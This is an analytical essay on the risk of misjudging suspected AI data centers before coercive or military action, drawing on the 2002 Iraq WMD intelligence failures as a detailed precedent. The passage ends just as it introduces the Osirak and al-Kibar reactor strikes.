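# Misattribution risk in military or coercive action against suspected AI facilities

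## What a suspected AI facility is, and how a judgment about it can be wrong

A suspected AI facility is a site that a foreign government believes is training or running advanced artificial intelligence (AI) of military or strategic importance. Misattribution is a wrong judgment about what such a site does, how far its work has progressed, who owns or rents it, or what the work is for. The term also covers a wrong judgment about who carried out an attack. The risk is now a practical one because governments treat AI as a source of national power and strategists openly discuss sabotaging or bombing rivals' AI projects. No publicly known strike has yet targeted a covert AI project, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, chiefly the long record of governments judging one another's hidden weapons programs.

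### Inside an AI data center

A suspected AI facility is normally a data center, a building full of computers that store, process and send data. The computers sit in racks about the size of refrigerators, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. Central processing units (CPUs) handle general tasks, while graphics processing units (GPUs) do the mathematics that AI needs. Fiber-optic cables and switches link the machines, backup power supplies and generators keep them running during outages, and cooling equipment runs constantly (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Roughly half or more of the electricity goes to the computing equipment and much of the rest to cooling it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing power that trains and runs AI models.

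An ordinary data center, which manages company and consumer records, relies mostly on CPUs. One that mainly handles AI may need tens of thousands of GPUs or similar chips (Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*), and its power and cooling differ as a result. A recent rack system from the chipmaker Nvidia draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*). Above about 100 kilowatts a rack needs liquid cooling, and many older buildings lack the wiring and plumbing for it (Clancy and Naugle, 2026, *AI Sovereignty*). The largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need $32 billion, more land than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. A site's signatures are features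 like these, which outsiders can observe and which indicate what the site does.

Signatures can show that a building houses a lot of AI compute. They reveal much less about what the compute is doing, and the main distinction there is between training and inference. Training produces a model by processing an enormous body of data in batches and adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch to improve its outputs. The chips divide this job among themselves, so they must repeatedly pause to combine their results. Inference runs a finished model to answer users' requests, which are largely independent of one another.

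Training and inference draw power differently. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months; Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 GPUs. When the chips pause together, a building's demand can drop toward a fifth or a quarter of its peak within seconds and then jump back, as Mughees and colleagues explain. In Meta's case the swings reached tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Power demand from inference follows user activity, which has daily and weekly cycles and irregular bursts.

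That contrast is real, but it is between workloads, the tasks chips are performing at a given time, and one building can host both. The physical differences may also be shrinking. Clancy and Naugle report power densities of 100 kilowatts or more per rack for training and 15 to 30 for inference, but add that newer AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, bring inference close to the intensity of training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which inference spreads to small urban sites near users and another in which it stays beside the training campuses, where an outside observer would find it hardest to tell the two apart.

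### What a state might do about one

The mildest responses are economic. Export controls bar the sale of advanced chips or the machines that make them, and sanctions cut a named company off from trade and finance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should track AI chips much as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the hardware. A state that tracks shipments can also seize them, by sending customs officers or a navy to stop chips on their way to the suspected site.

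Sabotage comes next. A cyber operation might corrupt a training run, or poison the model so that it learns the wrong things, without touching the building. In covert physical sabotage, an insider or agent might wreck cooling or power equipment while the sponsoring government denies any part in it. The most extreme option is a missile or drone strike, such as Iran's attack on two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) arranges much of this as a ladder of escalation and cites nuclear precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the threat of such sabotage could itself keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Clancy and Naugle add targets outside the facility,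 including electricity, water and skilled staff, as well as information campaigns that stir up local opposition to a project.

These actions rest on different judgments. A sanction targets a company, so it depends above all on knowing the owner or the customer. Corrupting a training run requires knowing that one is under way. A strike requires nearly every judgment to be right and, unlike an export control, cannot be reversed.

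### Five errors

A government can be wrong about a suspected AI facility in at least five ways:

- Wrong function: it bombs a commercial cloud, a data center that rents computing power to thousands of customers, in the belief that the building houses a weapons project.
- Wrong stage: it takes early experiments in a half-empty hall for the last weeks of work on a dangerous model.
- Wrong owner or tenant: it sabotages a cloud company's servers because it thinks an army is renting them, when the tenant is a drug company.
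- Wrong purpose: it correctly finds that a laboratory is training a powerful model, but mistakes a tool for scientific research for one that will plan cyberattacks.
- Wrong author of an attack: after malicious code ruins one of its own training runs, it retaliates against a rival state, when a criminal group planted the code.

Some of these questions are easier to answer from evidence than others. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, imagines an officer briefing superiors on a reconnaissance photograph. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, calls it "almost certainly" a military airfield, and predicts that its owners will probably lengthen the runway and make it a base for strategic aircraft. Kent treats the runway as close to plain fact. The airfield's military character is knowable, but the officer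 infers it from circumstantial signs. The prediction may concern something nobody can know, because the owners may not have decided yet.

Analysts can make the same mistake with a data center, moving from what they observe to claims about its use and its owner's intentions. A photograph can show that the site has cooling units and a substation. Analysts could find out whether the hall is training a large model, but probably not from the photograph. There may be no true answer yet to whether the owner will turn the model to military use, because a model is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military ends.

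Cloud companies often manage the buildings that house AI chips, so the name on the gate may not belong to the organization whose work is running inside. Epoch AI notes that Google and Amazon install chips of their own design, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's. If an observer could learn which chips a building held, they might be able to narrow down the operator, but they still wouldn't know who the tenant was.

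A judgment about who carried out an attack can also be wrong. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the problem with nuclear attack. Satellites detect missile launches and forensic scientists can analyze nuclear material, so a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay anonymous. Generous, Cook and Pruet think AI could make attribution harder by enabling cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are difficult to trace, and by generating disinformation about the culprit. A covert cyber intrusion is also an obvious way to sabotage a training run, so the risk of blaming the wrong attacker applies to AI facilities in particular.

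### False alarms, missed threats and confidence

A doctor who sees feverish patients in a place where malaria is rare can illustrate the terms analysts use for how such judgments go wrong. Diagnosing malaria in a patient who has flu is a false positive, and diagnosing flu in a patient who has malaria is a false negative. The base rate is the share of all the clinic's feverish patients who have malaria. Evidence is diagnostic if the doctor is much more likely to see it if one explanation is true than if its rivals are. Fever is barely diagnostic because, as Heuer (1999) points out in the chapter on *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. A blood test that finds the parasite is diagnostic. The doctor's confidence level describes how good the grounds for the judgment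 are. A doctor who has only spoken to the patient by telephone might call malaria unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment.

The base rate has an effect that intuition tends to miss. Take 1,000 feverish patients, of whom 10 have malaria, and a test that catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so a patient with a positive result has only about a 15 percent chance of having malaria. The general rule is

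odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the suspicion is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Here the fraction is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which is strong evidence, but it multiplies starting odds of only 1 to 99.

Heavy power lines and rows of cooling units barely change the odds that a data center is a secret military laboratory, because a commercial chatbot service would need them too. There are also many innocent candidates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 large American sites in its database held only about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. Most of the rest is in places that draw less attention. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows what fraction of all these sites hides a covert military project, but if that fraction is small, most alarms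 will be false even when the evidence is fairly good.

Confidence levels need the most care because readers confuse them with probabilities, and people already interpret words for probability differently. Kent recalls a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but the State Department's planners had understood something much lower. Kent's colleagues, who had approved the wording, had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US agencies, now defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

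A National Intelligence University paper released by the government in 2024 found that the agencies mostly used the same confidence labels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on the criteria for them. All of them looked first to the quality of the sources, and some also weighed the number of assumptions or the chance of deception.

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), or joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies, warns that even a high-confidence judgment "is not a fact or a certainty". In 2005 the agencies had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, and they conceded that they did not know whether it currently intended to build a weapon. Their view of Iran's purpose had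 changed more than their view of its equipment. Iran had by then resumed enriching uranium openly, but enrichment can supply a power station or a bomb, so the visible plant could not show which one Iran intended. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) saw the new estimate partly as a backlash against the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which had assumed Iraq's intentions and interpreted its capabilities to fit them.

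### Why weapons programs are the comparison, and where it fails

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology rather than to electricity or the printing press, because they see AI, like those weapons technologies, as dual-use, central to national power and capable of mass destruction. That description of AI is open to doubt, since most people use it as a chatbot or a coding tool. The comparison is still useful here because governments had to judge from a distance whether an ambiguous nuclear, chemical or biological plant was civilian or military. Some governments acted on their judgments, and later evidence often showed whether they had been right. Three differences between those cases and AI limit how far the lessons apply.

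AI leaves no radioactive or chemical trace, whereas work with uranium or nerve agents can shed material that inspectors detect long afterwards. The closest equivalent is the electricity used in training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show in simulation that a power meter could detect the regular cycle of training, which repeats roughly once a second. But other loads with a similar cycle also trigger the meter, and it can't show what the model is for or detect a run that ended before it was installed.

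The hardware is general-purpose. A uranium centrifuge is also dual-use, but it only enriches uranium, and an analyst can at least ask how much it has enriched and to what degree. The same GPUs can run a chatbot one day and help design a weapon the next. Even knowing the exact workload may not be enough to tell whether its purpose is military. Generous and colleagues link progress in AI for materials discovery to hypersonic missiles, tank armor and stealth, and a civilian laboratory looking for new materials might run much the same calculations.

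AI work, unlike a reactor, can also be moved or split among sites. Operators already route users' requests from one region to another, as *From Barrier to Bridge* describes. Splitting a training run is harder because the chips must keep pooling their results, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that advances in distributed training may defeat tests that look for tightly linked chips. A government could therefore identify a data center correctly and still strike it after the work had moved elsewhere. The largest training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, are presumably the hardest to move unnoticed.

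## The Iraq estimates of 2002 and how they went wrong

American judgments about Iraq's weapons before the invasion of March 2003 are the best-documented example of a government misreading a rival's hidden programs. After American forces occupied Iraq, investigators could compare the secret intelligence that analysts had used with what was actually there. The fullest public account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report. (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction: nuclear, biological and chemical arms.) President George W. Bush appointed the commission, which was led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had reached much the same verdict a year earlier in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

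### What the agencies claimed and what searchers found

On October 1, 2002, the agencies approved an NIE titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, looked for those programs.

| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and, if left alone, would probably have a weapon within the decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991, and a steady loss of the skills and equipment needed |
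| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons, and most of its program was larger and more advanced than before 1991 | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and probably its remaining bulk agent soon after |
| Mobile plants | Iraq had transportable plants for making biological agents | No such plants; two captured trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of renewed production |
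| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit | Correct |

The agencies also judged that Iraq's small unmanned aircraft were probably meant to spread biological agents. The Air Force dissented because it thought other missions were more likely, and the senators found that the reporting better supported the Air Force's view.

The agencies had high confidence in the biological judgment and only moderate confidence in the nuclear one, and both were wrong. The analysts had misjudged the strength of their evidence. According to the Senate committee, most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before 1991. Newer reporting supported the view that Iraq could make chemical and biological weapons and might have kept some old ones, but the analysts wrote without qualification in the estimate that Iraq "has" such weapons.

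The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had put relief from UN sanctions first and meant to resume weapons work later. The agencies were therefore roughly right about his ambitions but badly wrong about how far the work had progressed.

### The surprise of 1991

The errors of 2002 came partly from an earlier error in the opposite direction. In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected an organized program. After the war they learned that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had also underestimated the biological program, thinking before the war that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165 liters, along with 157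 bombs and 25 missile warheads armed with it.

The estimates were fairly restrained for several years afterward. The agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb once it restarted its nuclear program. In 1997 their joint committee on nuclear intelligence reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted, but added that six years had passed since the war and that the five to seven years might already have begun. UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign of major steps toward a nuclear program.

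The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. In its view, analysts went wrong when they began to treat a hypothesis as a presumption and to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission they would have needed a very well-placed and reliable human source to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. But according to the Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop, so the analysts were unlikely to get that proof.

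The presumption also affected what information the agencies collected. Senate staff found that intelligence collectors were instructed to find out where the weapons were and how many there were, but not whether they existed. Collectors and analysts assumed that sources who denied any weapons program were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported activity. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as "red teams" that argue the other side, but did not use them. They also skipped the usual outside review of the estimate because time was short. A senior official told the committee that outside experts would only have agreed with the estimate, as an "amen chorus".

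Britain made a similar mistake. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence, published in 2004, found that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced some assessments, so that worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became accepted wisdom. Governments might react the same way to a surprise in AI. If a rival revealed a model far more capable than foreign agencies had thought it could build, those agencies would have reason to distrust their own reassuring estimates, and they might overestimate the threat from the next ambiguous data center.

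### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-turning cylinder called a rotor. A strong aluminum tube can serve as a rotor or as the body of a rocket.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they would make poor rotors and were more likely for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter Iraqi artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, agreed with the Energy Department. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the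 government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes very unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

The Army's analysts could have found their error by checking the tubes against known rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in the Nasser 81 rocket. Iraq had used the same alloy in that rocket and told the IAEA so in 1996. Manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries also used the alloy in rockets. The Energy Department had circulated the Nasser's measurements in August 2001, but the center's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known them.

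The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that centrifuge rotors as wide as the tubes could enrich uranium, though badly. A prototype that Iraq had built before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Yet it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, a quantity an army could easily use for rockets. The department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

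CIA analysts argued that Iraq would build what it could, whatever the ideal design, and that old aluminum centrifuge designs were the only ones it had managed without extensive foreign help. The tubes resembled two of those designs. The Energy Department replied that one had never worked beyond a pilot plant and that the other needed thinner walls. Tests did not settle the argument. A contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies cited this in the NIE as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected to the method, and the contractor sent corrected data that the CIA took as proof that the tubes were strong enough. The CIA had kept the Energy Department's experts out of its testing. One of its analysts explained to Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that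 we wanted to prove".

The CIA and DIA thought no rocket needed tubes with dimensions as precise as Iraq had specified. The Energy Department noted that the specifications were still too loose for a centrifuge, and that inexperienced engineers often demand needless precision when they copy someone else's design. The NIE cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

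All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be modified into centrifuge rotors. When the CIA told senior officials about the dispute over the tubes' likeliest use, it also mentioned this consensus, and the commission found that many CIA and DIA analysts treated agreement about what was possible as evidence that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear program. But any tube of that strength and size might work in either a rocket or a centrifuge, so its suitability barely helps distinguish the two explanations. The exact match with the Nasser 81 rocket does help distinguish them, because someone buying rocket parts would order exactly those dimensions and a centrifuge builder probably would not.

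The Nasser 81 was a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications to see whether the tubes matched them. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Survey Group found a few facts that did not fit the rocket explanation well. Iraq had previously made these rockets from lower-quality tubes, and it accepted some poor local ones in the months before the war. The group attributed the strict specifications partly to bureaucratic pressure. The head of Iraq's military industries demanded quick results, and engineers who feared blame tightened the specifications without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. An analyst who judged the tubes' purpose by what a sensible rocket maker would order would have been misled. Inferring a data center's purpose from its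 size or cost carries the same risk, because companies and ministries also overbuild to impress their superiors or investors.

In one respect the tubes were easier to assess than AI chips, because their measurements matched one particular rocket and anyone who compared the two could see it. General-purpose chips can't be matched to a single use in this way.

### The truth as a cover story

Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, which was true. The CIA told policymakers that this was probably a cover story, and the Army's center called it a "poorly disguised" one. Both had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had a long record of hiding its real activity from foreign intelligence and planting false signs, which intelligence officers call denial and deception.

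Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the tubes are equally likely to be for centrifuges or for rockets. Iraq will say they are for rockets if that is true, and it will say the same if it is hiding a centrifuge plant. Because the statement is about equally likely in both cases, it should not change the analyst's odds, and counting it as a sign of guilt is a mistake. The commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts took facts that contradicted it as further support.

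Evidence is stronger when a deceiver could not easily have arranged it. Iraq declared in 1996 that it used the alloy in rockets, about five years before the shipment that started the dispute. Iraq could have prepared a cover story that far ahead, but that would have been odd. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, told investigators after the war that a rocket project would have been a poor disguise, because sanctions made it hard for Iraq to import anything.

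When satellites found no mobile weapons plant at a site where a source had placed one, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker cited years of fruitless searches by inspectors as an indication that the plants were "well hidden". Analysts also thought it suspicious that Iraq bought dual-use goods through front companies. But according to the Senate committee, Iraq often bought legitimate goods that way, because the UN's approval process was slow and secret deals made it easier for officials to skim money.

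### Curveball

The biological weapons estimate depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the agencies code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. The service passed on what he said but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence branch sent out almost 100 reports of his claims.

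Nobody took responsibility for checking whether he was honest. The DIA branch saw its role as passing reports along and believed that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge only whether his account was technically plausible and consistent with other information, which it was. In the NIE the agencies called him a "credible" defector, apparently meaning only that his story was plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

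Warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when an American official met him and noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was describing him as "out of control". Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, but analysts thought Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool them. In April 2002 a second foreign service said that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his story. A few months later, over lunch, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked officially.

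The two sides confronted each other at a CIA meeting on December 19, 2002. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that his reporting had declined once he had the equivalent of a green card. The CIA's leading analyst of Iraqi biological weapons replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The operations officer answered that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned other details from public sources, but the analyst prevailed.

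On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council without having heard of these doubts. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, before the speech. McLaughlin says he does not remember a warning, and the commission did not settle the matter. In January 2004, travel records showed that Curveball had not been in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons plant. The CIA finally questioned him directly in March and withdrew his reports in May.

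The agencies had cited four sources for the mobile plants, but three of them had supplied only one report each. One of the three later took his statement back. An Iraqi exile group had put forward another, whom the DIA declared a fabricator in May 2002. But the DIA did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

Curveball's story also influenced judgments on subjects he had not discussed. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little chemical program left. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

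### The forged Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about an alleged agreement by Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium yellowcake, a concentrated form of the ore. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who knew Niger, to ask about it. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, but recalled a 1999 meeting at which he thought an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss uranium.

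On October 9, 2002, days after the agencies published the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about an alleged deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that they were genuine. The CIA did not examine them for months and kept answering officials' questions without mentioning the doubts. In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, Bush cited a British finding that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

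IAEA staff recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as they reviewed them. They contained forged signatures, wrong titles and an out-of-date legal reference, and one gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the three reports in April 2003. Britain did not retract its claim. The Butler review called it well founded, saying it rested on other intelligence.

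Most agencies had given the Niger uranium story little weight, but the Energy Department relied on it in part when it judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The department had rejected the tubes as evidence, whereas the CIA and DIA would not have reached the same conclusion without them. The estimate therefore presented agencies with incompatible reasons as a majority that agreed.

### How doubts disappeared on the way up

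The same problems were worse in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning. The commission, which saw a selection of the articles on Iraq, found that they left little room for doubt and that some titles were more alarming than the text beneath them. Repeated articles on one subject seemed to confirm the danger even when they all relied on a single source. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another article, so one person's question could make a subject look more important to everyone else. Allied services also exchanged reports without naming their sources, so each could mistake the others' reports for independent support.

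Analysts also built one judgment on top of another without carrying the doubts forward, a fault that both inquiries called layering. For example, they based the claim that Iraq had added to its chemical stockpile in the past year on a judgment that trucks at ammunition depots were moving chemical weapons. They based that judgment on the presence of a certain type of tanker truck. The trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

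Part of the apparent increase in activity at the depots may have come from more frequent American satellite photography. Coverage of suspected weapons sites in Iraq more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know this and took what they saw in the additional pictures for more activity. An agency that began photographing a suspected AI facility every day instead of every month could easily make the same mistake.

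The NIE was rushed. Estimates normally take several months, but the Senate asked for this one within three weeks, and the agencies settled their differences in a single long meeting. Its roughly 90 pages contained caveats. On page 13 the agencies admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War, but by then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it.

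The unclassified paper that the government released in October 2002 gave the public even less warning. The Carnegie Endowment compared it with the secret estimate and found that the public version left out the box of confidence levels and the State Department bureau's long dissent on the nuclear program. Where whole agencies disagreed, the public version attributed the majority view to "most analysts".

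### Were the analysts under political pressure?

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analytical judgment. Its staff questioned the analysts involved, who all denied that it had. The CIA's ombudsman had looked into a related complaint in November 2003, using a broader definition that included shading judgments to please officials, and had also found nothing.

An Energy Department analyst admitted in testimony that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. CIA weapons analysts described managers who rewarded the consensus view and discouraged others. Such complaints were not limited to work on Iraq, though. In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of analysts in the CIA's weapons center said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the whole analytical branch.

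Critics thought the commission had asked too narrow a question. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that asking analysts whether they had ever changed their wording under pressure missed the stress of working for officials who openly disdained contrary views. The commission's mandate also did not cover how leaders had used the intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* noted that this subject was particularly controversial because Bush and others had made definite public statements on matters where the agencies had included caveats.

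Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, made the best-known case against the administration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlighted his statement that no policymaker had asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he complained that officials had used selected pieces of raw intelligence to make a point, without the analysis that should have gone with them. For example, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". *Tortured Truths* (Cirincione, 2005) recounts that her staff had heard months earlier that the Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets.

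The Senate committee examined the leaders' statements in a later report, published in June 2008 over the objections of most of its Republican members. It found that the agencies' estimates generally supported what leaders had said about a nuclear program, but that the leaders had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed with one another. The intelligence did not support the leaders' suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

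Defenders of the administration replied that it had believed what the agencies told it. *Politicizing intelligence?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2006) acknowledged in a correction that the Africa line in the State of the Union address had gone through the CIA. The belief that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs was also older than the administration. Kenneth Pollack, who served on President Bill Clinton's National Security Council, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the agencies had convinced him and his colleagues that the rebuilding was under way after the inspectors left.

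The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure in detail, doubted that pressure explained it. One of his arguments, which *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) set against Pillar's, is that the White House also wanted evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, but the agencies never moved toward its view. If pressure was distorting estimates, it should have distorted that one too. By contrast, a Carnegie Endowment study found that the sharp change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested policymakers had begun to influence the agencies unduly that year.

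The dates support Jervis on the direction of the error. The biological estimate began to rise in 2000, under Clinton, when Curveball's reports arrived, and the CIA had concluded by 2001 that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. The climate of 2002 may have had more effect on the tone of the estimate, particularly the shift from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned toward the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not explain this approach to their readers.

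### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

An inquiry into a disaster is bound to find faults, and similar faults may lie behind estimates that turned out well. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), a review of the British inquiry into the war, Jervis remarks that few people would have minded the agencies' excessive certainty if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. The commission's other cases were mixed. It rated the work on Libya a success because the agencies had correctly judged that Libya was trying to enrich uranium. They had somewhat overestimated its progress, though, and were apparently wrong about a biological program. They had also underestimated al-Qaeda's biological research. The Iraq case was chosen because the estimate failed, so it is not evidence of how often estimates fail, although it shows in detail how one can.

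Jervis's main conclusion in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) is that better work would have made the estimate less certain without fundamentally changing it. A passage from *Superforecasting*, reproduced by Econlib (2015), summarizes his view that the agencies' judgment was both reasonable and wrong. Given Saddam's past behavior, it was more plausible that Iraq was hiding weapons than that it had secretly disarmed and would not prove it. The commission partly agreed, writing that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and franker about what they did not know. It doubted that closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the outcome.

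More careful work on chemical and biological weapons would probably have lowered analysts' confidence without changing their conclusion. Without Curveball and the tanker trucks, they would still have had Iraq's history and its unexplained stocks, and "Iraq probably kept some" would have been a fair guess. On the nuclear claim, the most frightening of the three, careful work would probably have changed the conclusion too. The commission held that an even-handed look at the aluminum tubes should have pointed to rockets, and without the tubes the CIA and DIA would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The rest of the nuclear evidence was thin. The State Department's intelligence bureau, working with the same material under the same administration, declined to say that Iraq was rebuilding.

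Better intelligence would still not have given Bush certainty. In *Uncertainty and WMD* (2004), written soon after the senators reported, Michael Levi called it naive to think that flawless intelligence would have made the choice between war and peace obvious. An honest estimate might have told the president that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons, might be working on biological ones and showed little sign of a nuclear program, but he would still have had to decide whether that was enough to go to war.

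## Osirak and al-Kibar: two strikes on real reactors

An attacker can identify a building correctly and still be wrong about what it is for. On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, and on September 6, 2007, it bombed one that Syria was building in its eastern desert. Israel was right that both were reactors, but there were doubts about what each was for, how soon it could have supplied material for a bomb, and whether destroying it would help.

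Attacks like these are rare. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counted only three narrowly aimed attacks up to 2011: these two and the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43. Israel and the United States have since struck Iran, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) recounts. Two raids can't show how often governments get such judgments right, but both are unusually well documented. Iraqi scientists later wrote memoirs and gave interviews, and American officials explained their evidence on Syria to reporters at length.

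### The reactor France sold to Iraq

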